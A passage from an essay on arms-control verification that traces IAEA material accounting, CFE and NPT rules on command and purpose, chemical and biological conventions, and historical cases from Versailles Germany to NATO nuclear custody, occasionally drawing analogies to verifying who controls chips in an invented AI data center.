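New START's inspectors counted whole objects. Much of the material that the IAEA watches is powder, liquid or gas, which a plant divides, mixes and converts all year. The agency therefore works like an auditor. It divides a plant into areas, and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves each one. Periodically, often once a year, the operator also measures everything inside. The difference between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for:

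material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Here is a year at an invented factory that makes reactor fuel from plutonium.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 520 |
| Received | + 800 |
| Shipped | − 790 |
| Closing stock, as measured | − 525 |
| Unaccounted for | 5 |

The missing 5 kg may never have existed. Scales and chemical tests have errors, and some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves in waste. Suppose the measurement errors combine to a standard deviation of 4 kg. That is 0.5 percent of what the factory received, about the precision the IAEA expects from plants of this kind. Even if no one diverted any plutonium, the factory would then show a shortage of 5 kg or more in about 11 percent of years.

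Whether 5 kg matters depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA sets its significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the atoms are the fissile isotope uranium-235, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, and a skilled bomb-maker may need less. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

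Suppose the inspectors investigate any measured shortage above 6.6 kg, which keeps false alarms at an honest factory to 5 percent. If someone removed 8 kg of plutonium during the year, enough for a bomb, the probability that the measured shortage would exceed 6.6 kg is about 0.64. At a factory ten times the size with the same percentage measurement error, the standard deviation would be 40 kg and the threshold about 66 kg. The probability of detecting the same 8 kg loss would fall to about 0.07, only slightly above the false alarm rate.

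IAEA inspectors therefore supplement the balance with seals on containers and cameras over the places where material could leave, and they may ask for balances more often. They also take their own measurements, because an operator could hide a theft of plutonium by recording a false shipping weight.

The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of a significant quantity. It bases them on how long a state would need to make a bomb from the material, not on any estimate of whether the state wants one. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium that must first be extracted from used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

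Under the standard safeguards agreement, the technical conclusion of such an audit is only the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period, together with the limits of accuracy. The agency then uses these results and its other information to judge whether a state's material has stayed in peaceful use.

### Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it where Iraq said it was.

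After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider powers in Iraq. Within months its inspectors had uncovered a large secret programme that used giant electromagnets to enrich uranium, even though Iraq's declared uranium was still accounted for. Some of the plants were at sites Iraq had never declared. Other secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter on their routine visits. Iraq had also separated a few grams of plutonium there.

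Inspectors had correctly verified a declaration that left out most of what mattered. They could not have detected the omission with the accounting formula, because undeclared material is never counted in the opening stock or the receipts, so leaving it out creates no discrepancy.

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors came in November and correctly found that all the fuel was still in place, but their count didn't reveal that the government had already decided to use it in a weapon. The war interrupted the work. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

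Safeguards could still have detected the crash programme later, if Iraq had moved the fuel and inspectors had returned in time. But a material balance can detect a diversion only after material has left, and Iraq decided on the programme before moving any.

### South Africa

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium that it had been making for more than a decade without full inspection. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete. To do this, inspectors had to work out how much the country could have produced in years when they were not there.

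They used the operating records of the pilot enrichment plant and a simple physical fact. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating any. If F is the amount of natural uranium fed into the plant, and P the amount of enriched product, then

P = F × (x<sub>F</sub> − x<sub>W</sub>) / (x<sub>P</sub> − x<sub>W</sub>)

Here x<sub>F</sub>, x<sub>P</sub> and x<sub>W</sub> are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. In an invented example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, with 0.711 percent uranium-235, and makes product at 90 percent. If the waste contains 0.30 percent, the plant must have made about 458 kg of product. If the waste contains 0.35 percent, it must have made about 403 kg. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the waste figure therefore changes the result by 55 kg, enough for two significant quantities.

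The first calculations for South Africa left an apparent discrepancy. Further measurement of the waste, which nobody had expected to matter, helped to resolve it. In 1993 the agency found that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have made.

Inspectors had been checking South Africa's uranium for more than a year when President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining the treaty. The government had declared the metal without telling inspectors that it came from bombs. The metal's origin did not affect its weight or enrichment, so the government could declare the stock correctly without explaining its history.

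After the announcement, South Africa opened the former weapons programme to the agency. Inspectors talked to people who had worked on it, studied the records of the dismantling and watched the government make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. This cooperation provided the evidence about purpose. The reconstruction of past production also made it much harder for the government to hide a seventh or eighth bomb's worth of uranium while giving a convincing account of the other six.

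### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can choose to add to their existing safeguards. Under it, a state declares, besides its nuclear material, its uranium mines, its factories for sensitive equipment such as parts for enrichment centrifuges, and its research on making and processing nuclear fuel, even when the research uses no nuclear material. The state also describes every building on a nuclear site, which would have included the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had not visited.

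Inspectors can ask to see such places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. The state may shield commercial or military secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors can still get the answer they came for. Inspectors are supposed to look for inconsistencies, such as a country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, and the protocol rules out checking every line mechanically.

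This wider evidence lets the agency conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. Unlike New START's warhead totals, that conclusion is about purpose. But the agency reaches it by finding no sign of diverted material or hidden nuclear activities, and Iraq's plan of August 1990 would have left no such sign while the fuel stayed in its racks. The protocol also does not require a state to declare work on explosives or warhead designs that uses no nuclear material. To investigate suspected work of this kind in Iran, the agency needed documents and interviews.

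Neither the standard safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol covers who in a government could give orders about nuclear weapons. In a state that has renounced these weapons, the question is not supposed to arise, because there should be none. It matters a great deal in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep them, but those states accept IAEA inspection only voluntarily, and only on civilian material that they choose to offer. Safeguards do not cover their weapons or the officers who hold them.

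## Treaty provisions on command, control and purpose

Several agreements contain rules about who commands weapons, who controls them or what they are for. Negotiators had to tie these rules to something an inspector or a satellite could observe, as they did with New START's bombers. They managed this fairly often for rules about purpose but hardly ever for rules about command.

### Declaring the chain of command

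In November 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, to make a surprise attack or a large offensive harder to launch. An offensive needs organised units as well as tanks, so each country also had to report how it organised its forces. The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* requires "the designation and subordination" of every formation and unit down to the level of brigade or regiment, meaning its name and the headquarters above it.

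An invented entry might list the 12th Tank Regiment, subordinate to the 5th Division, at stated coordinates, with 90 tanks of a named type. If the country planned to move the regiment permanently to another division, it had to tell the other parties 42 days beforehand. If the number of tanks in the regiment changed by 10 percent or more, the country only had to report it afterwards, within five days.

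The Vienna Document has a nearly identical rule. It is a set of politically but not legally binding promises about military openness among the countries of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Governments report by 15 December each year, and the information is valid from 1 January. Switzerland, which never belonged to the CFE treaty, submitted a chart of its command organisation for 1993 under the Vienna Document.

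### Checking a tank regiment

Under the CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, foreign inspectors give 36 hours' notice of their arrival but name the base they want to inspect only after they land. The host then has up to six hours to prepare. The whole sequence can take as little as 44 hours. According to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website, this left very little time to move or hide large amounts of equipment.

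At the base, the host hands over a diagram showing which area belongs to which unit. The inspectors choose a regiment, and the host briefs them on how many weapons of each kind are present and where they are. If only 70 of the 90 declared tanks are there, the host must say where the other 20 are. Since more than 15 percent are missing, the inspectors may go there next to check. If there are more tanks than declared, the host must explain where the extra ones came from, when they arrived and how long they will stay. Up to nine inspectors then count the tanks themselves, with binoculars, cameras and tape measures.

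The diagram may be incomplete. At a practice inspection at Pushkin, in Russia, a US team leader pointed out that American satellites had seen inspectable areas missing from the host's diagram. The Russian escorts insisted that the diagram was correct, according to *Declared Site Access*, from the same history. The Americans could check the layout of the base against satellite images, but they had no comparable independent source for the chain of command.

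Inspectors could examine equipment "only in so far as is necessary to confirm visually their number and type". Escorts could also refuse them entry to any room whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide. A Soviet T-72 tank is about 3.6 metres wide, so the rule did little to hinder a search for tanks. But it could keep inspectors out of offices, radio rooms and operations rooms, where a regiment receives its orders, because these usually have narrow doors.

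Inspectors who find 70 tanks in the right sheds, and 20 more where the host said they would be, have good evidence that a tank regiment of the declared size is based there. But the tanks would look the same whether the regiment took its orders from the 5th Division, the army headquarters above it or the interior ministry. The commander can tell the inspectors which it is, and the 2011 edition of the Vienna Document includes a list of topics for such briefings. In December 2021 a Russian team visited US Army bases in Bavaria and was briefed on units from a cavalry regiment, an artillery brigade and an aviation brigade. However, a commander's briefing is another declaration by the inspected party. Intelligence agencies could test it better than inspectors, for instance by intercepting the regiment's messages to find out which headquarters sent them.

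Even an accurate chart would also leave out much of what a worried neighbour wants to know. It shows the permanent organisation, but a government can put a regiment under a temporary commander for one operation. The chart does not list who may order the regiment to open fire.

### The divisions that joined the navy

The treaty's first serious dispute was over whether it covered weapons regardless of which organisation commanded them. Before signing, the Soviet Union had transferred three motorised rifle divisions from the army to naval command, and had put other equipment under its rocket forces and civil defence. It then declined to count these weapons, arguing that the treaty did not cover those organisations. By February 1991 almost 5,500 items were in dispute, according to a US government paper, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

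American officials disagreed about the motive. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Pentagon tended to see "plain old chiseling" by the Soviet military. Others in Washington thought the generals were making a point about naval forces, which the United States had insisted on keeping out of the treaty. Satellite images of the tanks could not have shown why they were reassigned.

According to the Federation of American Scientists history, when the Soviet defence minister refused to count the equipment, the American negotiator James Woolsey told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to cap the weapons in its naval and coastal units and to make matching cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. According to the American paper, all equipment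 of the types limited by the treaty would now count "regardless of subordination", with stated exceptions. The naval units stayed outside the routine inspections, and inspectors could reach them only through challenge inspections, which the host had a right to refuse.

This fix suited a treaty about quantities. A change of command could no longer alter the count, so the signatories didn't need to consider who commanded the divisions when counting. An AI agreement could do the same by counting all 10,000 chips in the example data center, regardless of who rents them. A change of renter would then not affect the total, but inspectors would learn nothing more about the ministry's 3,000 chips.

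In 1999 the CFE members signed an *Agreement on Adaptation*, which came closer to a rule on control but never entered into force. It would have required all weapons in the limited categories to be "accounted for and controlled by a State Party". If a government could not exercise its authority over some of them, for example because separatists held them, any other member could have raised the matter for discussion.

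The original treaty also no longer acts as a check on Russia. Moscow suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the treaty's NATO members announced in response that they would suspend it too. The Vienna Document formally remains in effect, but Russia stopped sending its annual report after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

One provision of the Vienna Document deals more directly with intentions. A country worried by unusual military activity can demand an explanation and then call a meeting. Ukraine did so in April 2021, when Russian forces gathered near its border, and again in February 2022. Russia stayed away from the meeting in 2021 and did not give Ukraine the explanation it wanted in 2022. Observers could already see the troops and their equipment, but Ukraine wanted to know their purpose, and the procedure offered no evidence of that except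 Russia's own answer.

### "Control" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or "control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly". Article II forbids all other members to receive either. The treaty does not define "control".

In a 1966 draft, the United States proposed defining control as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without a concurrent decision by an existing nuclear power, but the final text omitted this definition. It covered both recognised and effective command authority. A German general would have had control of an American bomb if he had the legal right to fire it, or if he had obtained the codes without that right.

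It mattered because of NATO's nuclear sharing. The United States keeps nuclear bombs, about 100 by most estimates, at air bases in several European countries. American personnel guard the bombs, which have locks that open only with a code. Pilots from several of the host countries train to drop them. NATO says such a mission would need approval from the allies' Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister.

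In 1967, American officials took the legal view that keeping bombs on allied territory involved no transfer of the weapons or of control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty "would no longer be controlling". They showed this reading to Soviet diplomats, who did not object at the time. Defenders of nuclear sharing add that the treaty would probably not exist without this understanding, and that sharing gave countries such as West Germany a reason not to build their own bombs.

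Many non-aligned governments reject this reading. The treaty's text has no exception for war, and a treaty meant to prevent nuclear war would be of little use if it lapsed when one began. A Belgian or German pilot who took off with an armed bomb would have physical possession of it. Critics also argue that training pilots and equipping aircraft in peacetime prepares an indirect transfer, which the articles also forbid. They object to how the United States published its reading, in papers sent to the Senate in July 1968, just after the first countries had signed.

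The critics have a stronger case on the treaty's wording, and the defenders have a stronger one on its history, at least regarding what Washington and Moscow meant. Inspections could do little to settle either point. Both sides mostly accept that Americans hold the bombs in peacetime and that allied pilots would carry some of them in a war, but they disagree about whether this counts as a transfer.

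Still, the peacetime claim is one of fact, and no international body checks it. IAEA inspectors do not visit the vaults where the American bombs are stored, and nobody from outside NATO tests the locks or checks who knows the codes. American legislators who toured bases in Europe in 1960 worried about how weak US custody was, and they had far better access than any foreign inspector would get.

Russia, which for years had called NATO's arrangement a breach of the treaty, has since made the same kind of claim. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and defended this by saying that the United States had long done the same and that Russia would not hand over control. Analysts have used satellite pictures to follow the building of what looks like a storage site, but the pictures can't show whether a Belarusian officer could use any warhead stored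 there without Moscow's consent.

### Bombers that look like tankers

Negotiators had more success with purpose when the purpose required a particular machine. SALT II (1979), a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers to a combined 2,400, and later 2,250. The Soviet Union used some aircraft of a bomber type as tankers to refuel other planes in flight. Satellites could easily count these aircraft, but the Americans needed some assurance that they were not bombers.

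The treaty counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber unless its owner gave it "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features that "indicate whether or not these airplanes can perform the mission of a heavy bomber". The other side had to be able to verify them by national technical means, which in practice meant mainly satellites. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

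The rule replaced a question about plans with one about capability. An aircraft without a working bomb bay can't drop bombs from it, whatever its crew intends. The rule also left it to the owner to show a clear difference, since an aircraft without one counted.

The treaty was less strict about bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. Heavy bombers of existing types could be left out of this category if they looked different from the ones that carried the missiles, even if the difference had nothing to do with their function. The United States later added small curved fairings to the wings of the B-52Gs that it equipped with cruise missiles, so that satellites could tell them apart. Such a fairing helps identify missile carriers if the owner applies it honestly, but a B-52 can carry a missile without one.

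In at least one case, the Americans accepted an aircraft's role without visible proof. The Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft, closely resembled the Tupolev-95 bomber. The two governments agreed to treat it as a different type in its existing configuration and exempted it from the rule about observable differences. The text added that this set no precedent.

Neither country ratified SALT II, so the six-month deadline for the tankers never formally took effect. Both countries still observed the treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

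The CFE treaty used the same idea in a form inspectors could check up close. The Soviet settlement of 1991 included 753 armoured vehicles called MT-LBs, which would no longer be counted if the army turned them into ammunition carriers. Mechanics had to remove the seats along one side and weld ammunition racks in their place. An inspector could then have the doors opened and check that the vehicle no longer had room for a combat squad, without needing to ask what the army intended to carry. A workshop could cut the racks out again, but converting all 753 vehicles back would take time and people, and a later inspector could see that the racks were missing.

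### Chemicals in suspicious quantities

Many chemicals have no physical feature that marks them as weapons, as a bomb bay marks a bomber. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use the same chemical to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

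Inspectors can check the second half of the test by measuring. The convention lists the most dangerous chemicals, including the nerve agent sarin, in its Schedule 1. A country may hold a total of at most one tonne of these, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. If it has a main laboratory for making them, each reaction vessel there can normally be no larger than 100 litres, and the vessels over five litres can total no more than 500 litres. A laboratory of that size can make enough agent to test gas masks, but supplying an army from it would be difficult. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for its weapons programme.

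The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, also sends teams to ordinary chemical plants to compare each plant's production with its declaration and check that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. If a government suspects a hidden site, it can request a short-notice challenge inspection, though no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

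Quantity is a weak guide to purpose when a small amount is enough for an attack or a large amount is normal in industry. The 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, needed only a little nerve agent, which the attackers brought in a perfume bottle. The agent was still a chemical weapon under the purpose test, but it was not yet on any of the convention's lists, so industrial inspectors checking declared chemicals had no reason to come across it.

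Chlorine, by contrast, is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and every country with a modern water supply keeps it in bulk. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018, after Syria had given up its declared stock of chemical weapons. They relied on witnesses, samples, the remains of cylinders and information about helicopter flights. A stock check at a waterworks could not have shown this purpose in advance, and the investigators could establish it only after the attack.

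### Biological weapons and the VEREX study

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar test. It forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But it has no schedules, no permitted tonnage and no standing inspectorate. A country that suspects another can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself.

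A limit on quantity would be hard to design because organisms multiply. With enough food and space, one gram of bacteria that divide every 30 minutes grows to about a tonne in ten hours. A real plant takes longer because it has to move the culture through progressively larger vessels. Even so, an inspector who found only a few grams in a freezer could not conclude that a large stock was years away.

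In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to find out whether science and technology could help. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some worked from a distance, such as declarations, satellite pictures and surveys of scientific publications. Others required visits, such as interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments or people. For each measure, the experts considered how much information it would produce, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, how much it would cost, and what secrets it might expose.

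VEREX found no single measure that would be enough. Sampling can identify an organism, but a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to hold the same organism as a weapons laboratory. An audit might show that the vaccine laboratory grew far more of it than its vaccine required, and interviews might reveal whether the staff could explain why. The group therefore also looked at combinations of measures, and concluded in September 1993 that the measures could be useful to varying degrees in increasing confidence that countries were complying. It did not conclude that they could prove peaceful purpose, and it did not test the combinations against a country trying to deceive inspectors.

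The members then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed. In 2022 the members set up a new working group with compliance and verification on its agenda, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. A compromise package failed in December 2024, and the group had still not agreed when its August 2025 session ended. The following month Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system could be used to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory if both held the same organism.

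### A promise about where missiles point

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. A missile's target is stored as computer data, and the United States removed this data from some of its missiles. It set others, which needed a target at all times, to points in the open ocean. Clinton later told American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children.

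He had Yeltsin's word for this but no inspection to confirm it. An American inspector would have had to read the settings of Russian missiles, which Russia had strong reasons to keep secret, and the reading would have been valid only at that moment. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and leading critic of nuclear launch procedures, pointed out that either side could restore its targets within seconds. The pledge was therefore very weak evidence of what either country planned to do in a crisis. It may still have had some value as a political gesture, and a missile fired by accident while aimed at the ocean would do less harm than one aimed at a city.

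The tanker rule and the missile pledge both concerned what a weapon was for, but the tanker rule would have been harder to reverse. To turn 31 converted tankers back into bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to rebuild each one in a workshop while American satellites passed overhead. The welded racks and small reaction vessels gave inspectors a similar advantage, because a country would need time to replace them and might leave traces. Inspectors had no such advantage with chlorine, which could be used as a weapon without being altered.

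Negotiators could therefore make purpose verifiable when the forbidden use required a different physical object and changing back took long enough to be noticed. In the example data center, neither the ministry's search for ships in distress nor a promise to keep an officer in the decision to fire would meet those conditions.

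## Historical cases in which the count and control came apart

Governments have sometimes had a fairly accurate count of weapons but been mistaken, or disagreed, about who controlled them. This happened in Germany after the First World War, at NATO air bases around 1960, and in Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. Documents made public since then show what kind of evidence revealed who was in control, and what remains in dispute.

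### Germany: the arms and the General Staff

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men in ten divisions and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. It also regulated command by dissolving the Great General Staff, the officers who had planned Germany's wars, along with "all similar organisations", and forbidding Germany to revive them in any form (Article 160).

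Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany at any time, and the government had no right to refuse. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections in 39½ months of work, or about 28 a day. According to newspaper figures he quotes, Germany had destroyed almost six million rifles and more than 13,000 aeroplanes by the spring of 1922. Hansard (1922), the record of British parliamentary debates, reports that 33,484 guns and gun barrels had been surrendered by July and that all but 74 of them had already been destroyed.

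These tallies showed what was gone much better than what was left, because the inspectors had no reliable starting figure. The treaty took effect nearly seven months after Germany signed it. In the meantime the army demobilised without supervision, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, and Germany said it had destroyed others itself. As late as June 1920, the British government was giving Parliament German information that the inspectors had not checked (Hansard, 1920). The German authorities failed to hand over full lists of what they had held at the Armistice, whereas IAEA inspectors in South Africa later closed a similar gap with a plant's operating records.

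German records give a better figure for the hidden arms. On 26 February 1927, less than a month after the inspectors left, the army's commander, General Wilhelm Heye, told the cabinet what the army was hiding. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, gives his numbers.

| | Destroyed by mid-1922 | Illegal stock reported in 1927 |
|---|---|---|
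| Rifles and carbines | 5,855,000 | 350,000 |
| Machine guns | 104,000 | 12,000 |
| Artillery | 33,410 guns and barrels | 675 guns |

Some of the 1927 stock may have been newly made or imported. Heye also told the cabinet that the ammunition would last about one day of battle, and that the army had no tanks, heavy artillery or gas weapons. The limits on arms had therefore worked fairly well, despite the concealment.

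The rule about command worked much less well. General Hans von Seeckt, who ran the army from 1920 to 1926, spread the old General Staff's work over several offices. The most important was the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, which had sections for operations, organisation, statistics and training. A group inside it handled the army's secret collaboration with the Soviet Union. Colonel Charles Repington, a British military journalist, put the revived staff at 250 in early 1925. The treaty allowed Germany 4,000 officers, so a staff of that size could fit within the legal limit.

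The inspectors found it anyway, in 1923–24 according to Burns and Urquidi. In January 1925 the Allies gave Germany a list of six continuing breaches, the first of which was that the General Staff existed again under another name. A longer note later that year identified the Truppenamt as part of the substitute for the General Staff.

Repington credited surprise visits for the inspectors' chief discoveries, according to a cable in *German Armaments*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Informants also helped. For tips that led to hidden arms, the inspectors paid up to 2.5 percent of the arms' value, to a maximum of 10,000 marks, from funds that the German government had to advance. Tanner repeats the inspectors' claim to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe because it would be about one for every three people in Germany.

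In their report, the inspectors treated German obstruction as "strong presumptive evidence" of a breach, according to another cutting in Papers Past. But as in Iraq, obstruction did not necessarily mean guilt. Many Germans hated the inspectors and blamed them for closing factories, and crowds stoned their cars. The inspectors had better evidence from a factory at Wittenau, where they had found 113,000 rough castings for rifle barrels. The Allies kept the report's annexes secret to protect German informants.

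In 1933 a Belgian senator made public the inspectors' final report, which drew on the German army's regulations. According to Papers Past's *Germany’s Obligations*, the inspectors noted that Germany had organised its army as the treaty required but had written regulations suited to the forces of a great power. They concluded that the training was ultimately preparation for war, which they could not have inferred from the number of rifles.

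Historians disagree about whether the Truppenamt broke the treaty. Harold Gordon argued that it was legal and necessary. Burns and Urquidi partly support him, because the treaty named the Great General Staff but not the ordinary staff officers who run operations. However, the treaty also covered "all similar organisations", which makes this argument hard to accept in full. Still, even ten divisions need somebody to plan their training and movements, and the treaty allowed headquarters staffs for that. An inspector could tell a permitted headquarters from a forbidden General Staff only by finding out what its officers were planning. From 1925 the army's mobilisation plans were for 21 divisions and about 300,000 men, which is strong evidence that the Truppenamt was more than a permitted headquarters. But the army's own Ordnance Office considered those plans unrealistic for lack of weapons.

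There is also disagreement about how much the secret work mattered. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the small professional army as a core for later expansion, since all its illegally trained men together would not have matched the French forces already in service. When Hitler expanded the army, it was very short of trained staff officers.

Even the German cabinet's control over its own army is uncertain. In September 1922, during the negotiations with the Soviet Union, Seeckt wrote that the government must not take part in them or even officially know of them. Later research cited by Burns and Urquidi found that leading ministers in every cabinet of the 1920s had at least a general idea of the secret operations, and that some actively supported them. The operations broke the treaty whether or not the ministers approved, but the army was acting under civilian authority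 only if the ministers knew of the operations and allowed them.

The Allies had evidence about the General Staff but gradually stopped pressing Germany on it. In November 1925 their military committee still listed the General Staff among three unresolved points, but British troops began leaving the Cologne area that month as part of a political settlement with Germany. By December 1926 the General Staff was no longer on the list of open questions, and the inspectors left at the end of January 1927. In 1935, after Hitler rejected the treaty's military terms, the Truppenamt openly took the General Staff's name.

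So the case shows neither that inspectors cannot find a hidden command organisation nor that they find most of them. Burns and Urquidi report that captured German documents reveal no significant breach from the early years that the inspectors had missed, but they point out that treaty violators may not leave such documents behind.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them meant for allied aircraft and missiles. American law required the United States to keep custody and control of these weapons until hostilities began. American troops guarded the storage sites, and the armed forces kept a record of every weapon.

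Aircraft on alert made this arrangement harder to maintain, because a plane that had to take off within minutes needed its bomb already attached, with foreign crews and mechanics around it. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reposts a commentary on declassified documents, describes an even harder case, the Genie, a nuclear rocket for shooting down bombers. When war seemed near, an allied fighter had to take off carrying the rocket, which left American custody at takeoff.

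The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which the US Congress oversaw nuclear weapons, had been worrying about this for some time and discussed it in a closed session on 2 February 1960. Ramey recalls in *The JCAE and the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning, and that President Eisenhower publicly discussed custody later that day.

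Even American officials had difficulty finding out more. In the summer of 1960 a State Department official planned to visit the storage sites, but General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, objected and the department cancelled the trip. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified papers, has an internal memorandum about the trip, *Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960).

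A subcommittee of the Joint Committee did gain access that November and December, along with staff from the Atomic Energy Commission and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The bombs were accounted for. But Agnew later described a German base where fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs stood at the end of the runway with German pilots on duty. The only visible sign of American control was one young sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

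An inventory would have listed that bomb as one American weapon, at a known base, in American custody, all of which was true in some sense. A government memorandum published by the National Security Archive summarises the committee's view that this kind of custody was "fictional" and that in practice the United States and its allies jointly possessed and controlled the weapons. The committee also doubted whether the alert procedures complied with American law.

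### What a coded lock adds

The subcommittee recommended electronic devices to improve custody, according to a National Security Archive transcript of a later committee session. These devices became known as permissive action links. They are locks built into a weapon that keep it inoperable until someone enters a preset code.

Officials considered five programmes for fitting the locks. OpEdNews describes the narrowest, which covered only the warheads on Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the weapons on allied alert aircraft. Officials may have rejected it because it would have singled out the allies. In the spring of 1962, President Kennedy decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. The National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that his officials explained this decision to the committee on 1 May. In June, Kennedy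 ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American units.

Before the lock was introduced, a pilot who took off with a bomb might have been able to use it, and the main obstacle was the sentry. Afterwards, he would also have needed a code kept somewhere else. An inventory shows where a weapon is and who is supposed to be looking after it, but it doesn't limit what the person standing next to the weapon can do. People with enough time and skill might eventually defeat a lock, but it gives the owner time to recover the weapon.

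A locked nuclear weapon and an unlocked one could look the same from outside. In 1965, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a newspaper report (Papers Past), described American nuclear weapons mounted on German F-104 fighters on quick-reaction alert. An observer counting aircraft and bombs would have seen much the same arrangement that alarmed the subcommittee five years earlier, even if every bomb now had a lock. The United States knew which weapons had locks because its laboratories had built them. To check for a lock, a Soviet inspector would have had to look inside a nuclear weapon, which no American government was likely to allow.

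An inspector who confirmed that a missile's lock worked would also not have learned who had the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the unlock code for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, anyone in the launch crew could have opened the lock.

A similar lock on the defence ministry's 3,000 chips in the example data center would let jobs run only with a code held by a named officer. It could stop the system administrator from starting jobs on his own, as long as his master password did not also unlock the chips. But the colonel already signs whatever the software proposes, and would presumably enter the code just as readily.

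In 1960 the subcommittee found a weakness in the arrangements but no ally who was using it. Its visit can't be used to estimate how likely an unauthorised flight was, because it saw only a selection of bases over a few weeks and no allied pilot is known to have taken off with a bomb against orders.

### Ukraine's inherited missiles

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, part of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. United24 Media's *Ukraine Once Held 1,900 Nuclear Warheads* (2025) lists 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers, about 1,900 warheads for them, and up to 4,000 smaller tactical weapons. Another common estimate is 33 bombers and about 1,700 strategic warheads. The missiles account for 1,240 warheads (130 missiles with six each and 46 with ten), so the two totals must differ mainly in the bombers and their weapons, which were also the hardest items to count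 under New START.

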